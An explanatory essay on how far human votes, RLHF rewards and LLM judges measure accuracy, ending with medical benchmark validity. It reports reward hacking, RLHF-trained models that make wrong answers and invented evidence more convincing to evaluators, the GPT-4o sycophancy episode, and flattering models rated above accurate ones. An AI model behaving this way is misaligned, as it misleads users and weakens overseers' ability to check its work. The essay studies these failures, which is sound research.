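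Preference votes can't be assumed to measure accuracy, but they do carry some information about it. Zilinskas and colleagues found that compar:IA's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and at 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Adjusting the ranking for formatting didn't raise either correlation, possibly because stronger models also format their responses better, which is the known weakness of style control.

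Miroyan and colleagues tested this more directly by entering Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena's ordinary text site with and without web search. They hid the citations so that these couldn't influence visitors' votes. Overall, neither version did significantly better, but visitors preferred the one with web search for factual questions. They may have preferred it because its facts were right, or because its exact dates and figures looked convincing.

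Votes can separate strong models from weak ones, and they come closer to measuring accuracy when voters can check the answers. In Jung and colleagues' data, MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in votes on mathematics, where it was fourth in accuracy. A buyer who chose a model by its mathematics votes would have got a good one, though not the most accurate. A company could reasonably rely on votes alone to choose a model for writing birthday messages, but to choose one for calculating taxes it needs a test with an answer key, because Jung and colleagues saw voters choose the wrong answer on tax, among other subjects.

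## What training on human approval does to correctness

Developers use votes to rank models and, through RLHF, to train them. They usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, but with a strength for each response instead of each language model. People don't usually read the responses that the language model writes during training, so correctness affects the reward only as far as the reward model learned to recognise it from the original votes.

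An invented example shows what can go wrong. Let *c* be the share of answers that are right, and let *a<sub>R</sub>* and *a<sub>W</sub>* be the shares of right and wrong answers that people approve. Overall approval is then

$$A = c\,a_R + (1 - c)\,a_W$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 70% of them. Overall approval rises to 75%, but half the answers are still wrong.

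The model could also have reached 75% approval by getting more answers right. At the original approval rates, it would have needed to get 87.5% right. A developer who sees only the approval figure can't tell which happened. A right answer used to get 40 points more approval than a wrong one and now gets only 10 more, so another round of training on fresh votes would reward correctness less.

Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the predicted reward keeps rising but the quality it stands for doesn't. Developers can often spot it by reading a few responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) list earlier cases, including a summariser that scored well on an automatic measure even though its text was barely readable, and a model that learned from upvotes to write longer but worse answers. They wanted to know whether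 ordinary RLHF also produces errors that people miss.

### Before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a small model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

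Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, one using a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model that learned from Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

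People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which version produced it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
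|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the task-specific training, the evaluators would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin.

The last column covers only items that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each row, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. All three increases are larger than that. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten evaluators, and it is only just significant when the analysis compares each evaluator's error rates before and after (p = 0.049).

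The evaluators worked at least as hard after the models were trained on human approval. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

One programming problem shows how evaluators missed errors. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout let an evaluator see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its logic was hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on writing three tests, all of which the program passed.

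Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for correctness. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than under the other rewards. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing, because the reward depended only on which option it chose, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A developer who chose between the models by approval rate would probably have rejected the more accurate one.

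### Questions without their stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the language model, and it didn't pass the story to the reward models at all. GPT-4o compared the full and cut versions and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

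In the formula, *c* stayed near one half, and the language model could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues trained models with this code, the models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of a realistic evaluation. This reasonably justifies limiting the reward model's information, since many Arena voters don't look anything up either, but it only weakly justifies hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper doesn't mention either restriction.

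Chandna and colleagues reran the version with a general reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, the predicted reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, a clear case of over-optimisation. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

In another run, they kept the newer model but left the stories out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from supplying the stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original decline, although their summary says it does. The older model or its prompt must have contributed.

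The rerun did not include the human evaluation, so it can't rule out that a model with 72% accuracy could still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers. It also did not include the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problems and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that training a model on a reward that misses errors can make those errors harder for people to detect. The results are a poor guide to how much this happens in commercial training, because a developer would normally make sure that the model could read the text it was answering questions about.

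### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when an independent judgement would be more useful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of it. According to the summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), the study found that models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them, and that human preference data could favour a response that agreed with the user even if it was no more truthful.

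According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

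OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

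The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a trial that counts those ratings will show an improvement. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI's account is less useful for estimating how much harm the thumbs ratings did, because the update combined several changes.

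### How people rate agreement

Experiments confirm that people tend to rate agreeable responses highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model.

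In all three experiments, people who got the sycophantic responses rated them higher, trusted the model more and became more convinced they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025), which covers two of the experiments, reports a 9% difference in rated quality in each. The experiments show that people may prefer the response that makes them less likely to reconsider, but they don't measure factual accuracy, because a Reddit verdict isn't a fact.

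Naveed and Fain compared ratings with accuracy more directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested each version on general knowledge and on questions about common misconceptions, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Instruction | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Respect rating, relative to the first row |
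|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0 |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 |

People rated the version that put accuracy first as much less respectful and were less satisfied with it. They gave the other three versions similar ratings, even though their accuracy under pressure ranged from 8.7% to 59.6%. Training on ratings like these would discourage the most accurate version and do little to distinguish an ordinary model from one that almost always gives in to pressure.

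These participants were discussing opinions and never saw the accuracy tests, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. Tone probably doesn't fully explain such preferences, though. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately, with warm and machine-like versions of each response, and people still preferred the sycophantic ones.

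Other experiments suggest that the appeal of agreement has limits. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that perceived quality rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once they became openly sycophantic.

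Training on approval may favour agreement only up to the point where people notice the flattery, but a short trial can end before they do.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text chats. The AI systems moved the other person's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

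Most of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Practice had led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims without making them significantly more persuasive, but the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation.

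Policy positions have no answer key, so changing someone's mind about one isn't an error. But a reply that makes more claims is more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with three claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with 15 claims has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>). The longer reply can be more persuasive and more likely to contain an error, even though each claim is just as reliable. It also takes longer to check, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers already missed most of the errors in assertive text.

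Training can also make a model more persuasive while it remains unreliable. Wen and colleagues' reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. One invented passage gave precise figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

### Checking answers and helping evaluators

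A developer can reward correctness directly when an answer key or a set of tests exists. In Wen and colleagues' control, which did this, accuracy rose and people approved far fewer wrong answers than after training on the other rewards. The programmers who judged the control model's code also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

However, the reward that produced the misleading programs was also an automatic check, which used two easy tests, while the control used the full set. The value of a checkable reward therefore depends on the quality of the check, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro found weak tests even in a prominent benchmark. Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the explanation unchecked, as the reading model's unconvincing arguments show.

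Many requests, such as those for advice about a friendship, have no answer that a developer can test for correctness, so the reward has to include some human judgement. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them, and the GPT-4o update suggests that the balance between signals matters as much as the choice of signals.

Assisted evaluation is meant to improve the human judgement instead. Wen and colleagues list methods such as dividing a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model criticise the answer, and having two models debate it. They note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The programmers in their own study could run any test they liked, but still made more mistakes judging answers after the model was trained with RLHF. A tool is therefore of limited use if the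 evaluator has to know where to look.

Giving the evaluator the source material is more promising. In Chandna and colleagues' runs with the newer model, restoring the stories raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. But both the language model and the reward model received the stories, so the runs don't show how much of the gain came from better evaluation. The Berkeley students' checks of Arena votes are better evidence that looking things up helps people catch errors.

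Wen and colleagues also tried to detect errors without evaluators by using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' RLHF model. A probe that detects flaws researchers introduced deliberately may therefore miss flaws that training produces by accident.

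## Language models as judges

People take minutes to check a response and still miss many errors, so benchmark makers often use an LLM judge to grade responses instead. A judge can be used to predict which response people would prefer or to check whether a response is correct, and a judge that is good at one task may be poor at the other.

### From prompt to verdict

*TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt for comparing two responses. The model must act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, and give a brief explanation. It must then give its verdict as the letter A, B or C in square brackets, where C means a tie. A program searches the output for that letter. If the output doesn't follow the format, the comparison has no verdict, which happened up to 3.8% of the time in an early test by Zheng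 and colleagues.

A judge can also score one response at a time instead of comparing two. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models, since 50 models make 1,225 pairs, but it may miss small differences. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference answer.

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with those people give to some of the same responses. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, three legal experts graded each response to a sample of at least 10% of the questions in each area. The researchers then chose the judge whose scores correlated best with the experts'. Correlation is a good check on how a judge orders responses, but a judge that scored every response ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly.

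### Agreement with people

MT-Bench is the source of the claim that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge the same responses in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of comparisons, while two people agreed on 81%.

Both figures leave out ties, and the 85% also leaves out comparisons on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed. Leaving out those comparisons makes inconsistent judges look better than they are. On a sample of Arena votes, GPT-4 matched visitors 87% of the time by this method, and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, GPT-4 matched them 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 54%, where chance agreement would be 33%.

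GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, compared with 81% between people, does not show that GPT-4 judged better than they did. If every comparison were equally hard, two people who agree 81% of the time would each pick the more popular response about 89% of the time. A judge that always picked the popular response would agree with a randomly chosen person about 89% of the time, even if that response was always wrong. GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on the models being compared, rising from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

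Judges and people can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that judges may favour answers with citations even when the citations are invented, much as voters in Search Arena rewarded irrelevant ones. It adds that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. Agreement also depends on whose labels the researchers use, since the judges Jha tested agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

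While collecting the MT-Bench votes, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's verdict when it differed from theirs. People considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Agreement rates can't show whether GPT-4 noticed something people had missed or its explanation persuaded them of something false.

### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of position by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then asking judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time and whichever came second 5% of the time. Claude-v1 favoured the first 75% of the time. This was a hard test because the answers were very similar. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins both times. This removes the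 advantage of going first but turns many comparisons into ties.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether judges favor longer answers. It took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. This test isolates the effect of length better than Arena's style control, because in Arena a longer answer may also explain more.

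Self-preference is harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 reword human-written passages while keeping the facts the same. On a five-point quality scale, GPT-3.5 gave the human passages in one dataset an average of 4.00, its own versions 4.13 and LLaMA-2's 4.19. Chen and colleagues call this self-preference, but GPT-3.5 rated LLaMA-2's versions higher than its own. When the prompt asked how well each passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference. LLaMA-2's preference for model-written text shrank on one dataset and grew on the other.

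These measurements come from older judges, so the size of each effect may be different now. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists position and prompt wording among the causes of systematic error. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges can also give the same text different ratings when they rate it again.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect of a newer judge's errors by comparing six models' win rates as judged by GPT-4.1-mini with their win rates in Arena votes. The judge's win rates were biased for all six models. They also found cases in which judges' verdicts changed the ranking. This test treats the votes as correct, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases where the voter was wrong.

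### Pairs with a known right answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges against answer keys in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Each of the resulting 350 pairs contains a right and a wrong response from the same model, so the two are similar in style. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it favours the right response both times, or favours it once and calls a tie once.

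| Judge | All pairs | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | 67.5% | 100% |

GPT-4o clearly did better than random guessing, though Tan and colleagues understate the difference by calling it slight. A judge that flipped a coin for each order of the two responses would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. Still, a developer could hardly rely on GPT-4o to mark hard questions.

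The judges' scores were close to the share of problems that the same models could solve, which was 54.6% for GPT-4o and 64.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The match was looser within subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it. When Tan and colleagues built a new set of pairs from Claude's own responses, Claude's score as a judge fell to 44.8%. A judge is therefore least reliable on problems it can't solve, which is a particular concern when it grades models stronger than itself.

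Newer judges can do much better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores from 67% to 94% for seven of them, depending on the judge and on which of two test conditions was used. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 154, the number of knowledge pairs, so the scores probably cover only those pairs and should be compared with o3-mini's 67.5%. The same seven judges scored only 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, which is based on Arena votes. Recognising the right answer and predicting a vote seem to be quite different tasks, although inconsistent voting would also keep the Arena-Expert scores low.

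### Reference answers and narrow questions

Zheng and colleagues found that a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even on a mathematics problem it could solve when asked separately. They tested it on ten problems, showing it the responses in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to six, but it often copied a mistake from the responses. When it solved the problem without seeing the responses and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in only three cases. The test was small, but the improvement was large and required no human answer key.

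Giving the judge a correct reference answer makes the task even easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), several judges each receive the question, the reference answer and the response, return "true" or "false" with an explanation, and settle the result by vote. Deciding whether two answers match still takes some judgement. For example, the guidelines for human markers in *Judging the Judges* (2024) count "December" as wrong when the reference is "December 20", but accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is true.

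Judges can match people closely on questions this narrow. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time when both marked answers to factual questions under the same guidelines. In *FACTUM* (2026), a judge decided whether sources supported particular statements. Its average kappa with two human assessors was 0.68, compared with 0.71 between the assessors, though the comparison covered only 100 judgements. Its labels changed by less than 1.5% when the researchers varied the randomness of its output. OpenAI also compared a judge with physicians for its medical benchmark, HealthBench.

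The argument for using a judge is strong in such cases. A judge can apply one set of instructions to thousands of responses for little money, and a developer can use the same version again later. Having people carefully check a sample then costs far less than having them mark every response.

### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose that two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. A judge accepts 90% of both models' right answers. It also accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's, because the second model writes more persuasively. The measured scores are

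$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$$

The second model appears to be eight points better, although the two are equally accurate.

Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that statisticians developed for medical tests. If *p* is the measured score, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the true accuracy is

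$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Experts can estimate *s* and *f* by labelling a sample. Suppose they label 200 random responses from each model and find 120 right and 80 wrong in each sample. The judge accepted 108 of the right answers from each model, so *s* is about 0.90 for both. It accepted 24 of the first model's wrong answers and 40 of the second's, so *f* is about 0.30 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The corrected scores are (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60% and (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 60%.

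A developer might try to save money by using one correction for both models:

| Source of the error rates | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66% | 74% |
| First model's labels, used for both | 60% | 73% |
| Both models' labels, pooled | 52% | 68% |
| Each model's own labels | 60% | 60% |

Pooling the labels doubles the false lead to 16 points. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, which enlarges any gap between the scores, including one caused by the judge.

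The shared correction works if the judge treats right answers the same way whichever model wrote them, and does the same for wrong answers. The models can differ in accuracy, and Lee and colleagues show that their method remains unbiased when the share of right answers changes. But a more persuasive model changes *f*, so a developer should collect new labels after RLHF, which made wrong answers more convincing to people in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Adjusting for features such as length may help. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes calibrating a judge separately for different groups of responses, but warns that this may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

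The correction also adds uncertainty. With 200 expert labels per model, the 95% margins are about ±9 points for the first model and ±14 for the second, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of other responses. The expert labels alone give 60% for each model with a margin of ±7 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate here by ignoring the judge.

A simpler correction subtracts the judge's average overestimate in each labelled sample, which is 6 points for the first model and 14 for the second. The corrected scores have margins of error of about ±6 and ±7 points, so using the judge narrows the margin slightly for the first model and not at all for the second. This method requires the labelled sample to have the same share of right answers as the full test, as a random sample of each model's responses should.

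Lee and colleagues compared their correction with using human labels alone for seven judges on Arena data. No judge was accurate enough for the correction to give a more precise estimate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

All of this assumes the experts are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they aren't, the corrected score estimates how often they would accept an answer. The paper also shows how to allow for known human error rates, provided the judge's mistakes are independent of the experts' once the true answer is fixed. Persuasive writing is likely to break that condition by misleading both on the same answers.

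### When several labels are defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the usual method of validating judges can select the wrong one when questions have no single true label. A rater asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but the form accepts only one answer. Human raters and the model judge may choose differently in such cases, which lowers the agreement rate as if the judge had made an error.

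Suppose there are 100 comments, where 60 are clear cases and 40 could reasonably go either way. Human raters choose "no" for all 40 ambiguous comments. Judge X labels every clear case correctly but chooses "yes" for the ambiguous 40, so it agrees with the raters on 60 comments. Judge Y gets ten clear cases wrong but chooses "no" for the ambiguous 40, so it agrees with them on 90. The usual method selects Y, although all of X's labels are defensible and ten of Y's are not.

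Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with these fuller ratings, though the typical difference may be much smaller.

The better judge also depends on how someone will use the labels. A website that wants to remove anything a reasonable person might call toxic would prefer X. One that removes only clear cases might prefer Y, because X would delete all 40 ambiguous comments. Guerdan and colleagues account for this by having the evaluator set how many raters must consider "yes" reasonable.

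Their method also doesn't work on most existing data. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) notes that most datasets have only one human label per item, so researchers can't tell whether the annotator thought another label was equally reasonable. They would have to ask people again, either letting them choose every reasonable label or adding a "maybe" option that means both answers are defensible.

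## Medicine: exam scores and clinical performance

Researchers can check medical benchmarks against unusually good outside evidence. Hospitals record what doctors decided about real patients, and researchers can test a chatbot in a randomised study, much as they would test a drug. Language models have been passing medical licensing exams for several years, so it is now more useful to ask what their scores predict.

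### What a licensing exam assumes

A licensing exam covers only part of what a doctor must be able to do. It can be this narrow because candidates have been through medical school, where teachers watched them question and examine patients, and most will start work under supervision. Spain's specialty exams lead to further training rather than independent practice, and candidates' academic records also affect their ranking.

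Among people with this background, a correct answer is evidence of more than the ability to recall one fact. A student who knows how to treat a blood clot in the lung has probably also met breathless patients and learned what to ask them. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* that examiners test retained knowledge because they assume people can apply it. People mainly struggle to remember everything, whereas a model can store vast amounts of medical knowledge and still apply it inconsistently.

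The exam therefore works like the employer's block test that Cronbach and Meehl describe, which is useful only if its score correlates with the ability that matters. Alaa and colleagues note that researchers have compared American doctors' licensing scores with their later professional success. Those results are about doctors, so interpreting a model's score the same way requires similar evidence about models.

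### Exam answers and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Of these, 60% evaluated models on public benchmarks based on medical exams and 40% used hospital data. MedQA was the most common benchmark, so the researchers tested its validity in three ways against records from a large academic hospital.

For criterion validity, they took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten patients whose doctors had written that drug or diagnosis in their plan. They then calculated

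$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on hospital case} \mid \text{correct on MedQA})$$

The first three columns below come from their results. The last column follows from the other three if the overall hospital score covers the cases matched to every question.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases when MedQA answer was right (α) | Hospital cases when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
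| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

α can't be high for a model that does badly on hospital cases. Even if all of PMY MedLlama's hospital successes had matched exam questions it answered correctly, its α would have been only 0.36 / 0.75, or 0.48. Alaa and colleagues say that α should approach 1 for a perfectly valid test, and they conclude that exam answers predict little because α is only slightly higher than each model's overall hospital score. The last column gives a fairer comparison. PMY MedLlama did much better on hospital cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly (45% compared with 9%), while GPT-4 did only slightly better (29% compared with 26%).

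The general drop from MedQA to hospital cases also has several possible causes. Part of it probably comes from the format, since MedQA is multiple choice and the hospital notes came without a list of answers. Every model's MedQA score fell when Alaa and colleagues added more options. GPT-4 also often gave no answer to the hospital cases, which lowers its score but doesn't show that its medical knowledge was wrong. A doctor's plan is an imperfect answer key too, since another drug may have been just as suitable.

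To assess construct validity, the study compared how the models ranked on MedQA and on the hospital cases. Llama 3 did best on the hospital cases but came sixth of seven on MedQA. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.04, or 0.12 without GPT-4. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital that chose among these models by their MedQA scores would have chosen badly.

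To assess content validity, the researchers used a program to extract medical concepts from the exam questions and patient notes, and sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA covered a range of situations but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The patient notes contained far more concepts than the questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Exam writers leave out most irrelevant details, so MedQA hardly tests whether a model can find the important ones.

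These tests are a proof of concept from one hospital. Alaa and colleagues suggest that other hospitals run similar ones on their own records and publish only the results, which would keep patient data private.

### Knowledge and practice scores

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as both. They report that the best models score 84–90% on knowledge and 45–69% on practice, and conclude that exam scores are misleading evidence of readiness for clinical work.

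The gap compares percentages that mean different things:

| Practice benchmark | Best result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| DiagnosisArena | 45.8% (o3-mini) | Correct first diagnoses on difficult journal cases |
| HealthBench | 60% (o3) | Points earned on physicians' rubrics |
| MedAgentBench | 69.7% (Claude 3.5) | Tasks completed in a simulated records system |

Practising doctors average 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases, while o3-mini scores 45.8%. So a low score on difficult cases doesn't mean that a model is worse at diagnosis than a doctor.

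The figures for knowledge are also inconsistent. The review's detailed table gives best scores of 78.6% on MedQA and 72.4% on a set of Indian entrance exams, both below the stated range of 84–90%. The review classes a Spanish licensing exam as a test of knowledge and a Swedish one as a test of practice. Its claim that models score 40–50% on safety depends on a single benchmark, for which it elsewhere gives an average of 54.7%. Gong and colleagues have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with their firm conclusion.

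Research with conversations gives better evidence of a gap between exam scores and clinical performance. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% on written case descriptions and 62.7% in multi-turn dialogues with patients. Doctors also have to get information through conversation, so this drop is more relevant to clinical work than a difference between two unrelated benchmarks.

### Questions that are hard for people

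In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested whether exam questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. They used 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 specialty exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran 12 configurations, made up of six model settings from OpenAI and Anthropic with two prompts each.

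The best configuration, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, answered 94.8% of the questions correctly and missed one of the 203 in medicine, where the average candidate scored 65.3%. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so only the other 160 could distinguish between them.

The researchers then compared the share of candidates who answered each question correctly with the share of configurations that did, and found a correlation of 0.40. High model scores inevitably weaken this correlation somewhat, so the researchers simulated the results they would expect if the models were simply stronger candidates who found the same questions hard. The simulations gave an average correlation of 0.63 and about 51 questions that most candidates missed but every configuration got right. The real results had 147 such questions.

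Models therefore seem to have a different pattern of strengths from human candidates, as the argument about human training would predict. A question about a rare enzyme can be hard for candidates because few of them remember the enzyme, and easy for a model that has read about it many times. This difference doesn't make the model worse at medicine, but it means a reader can't assume that a model with a score of 95% has the other abilities of a doctor with that score.

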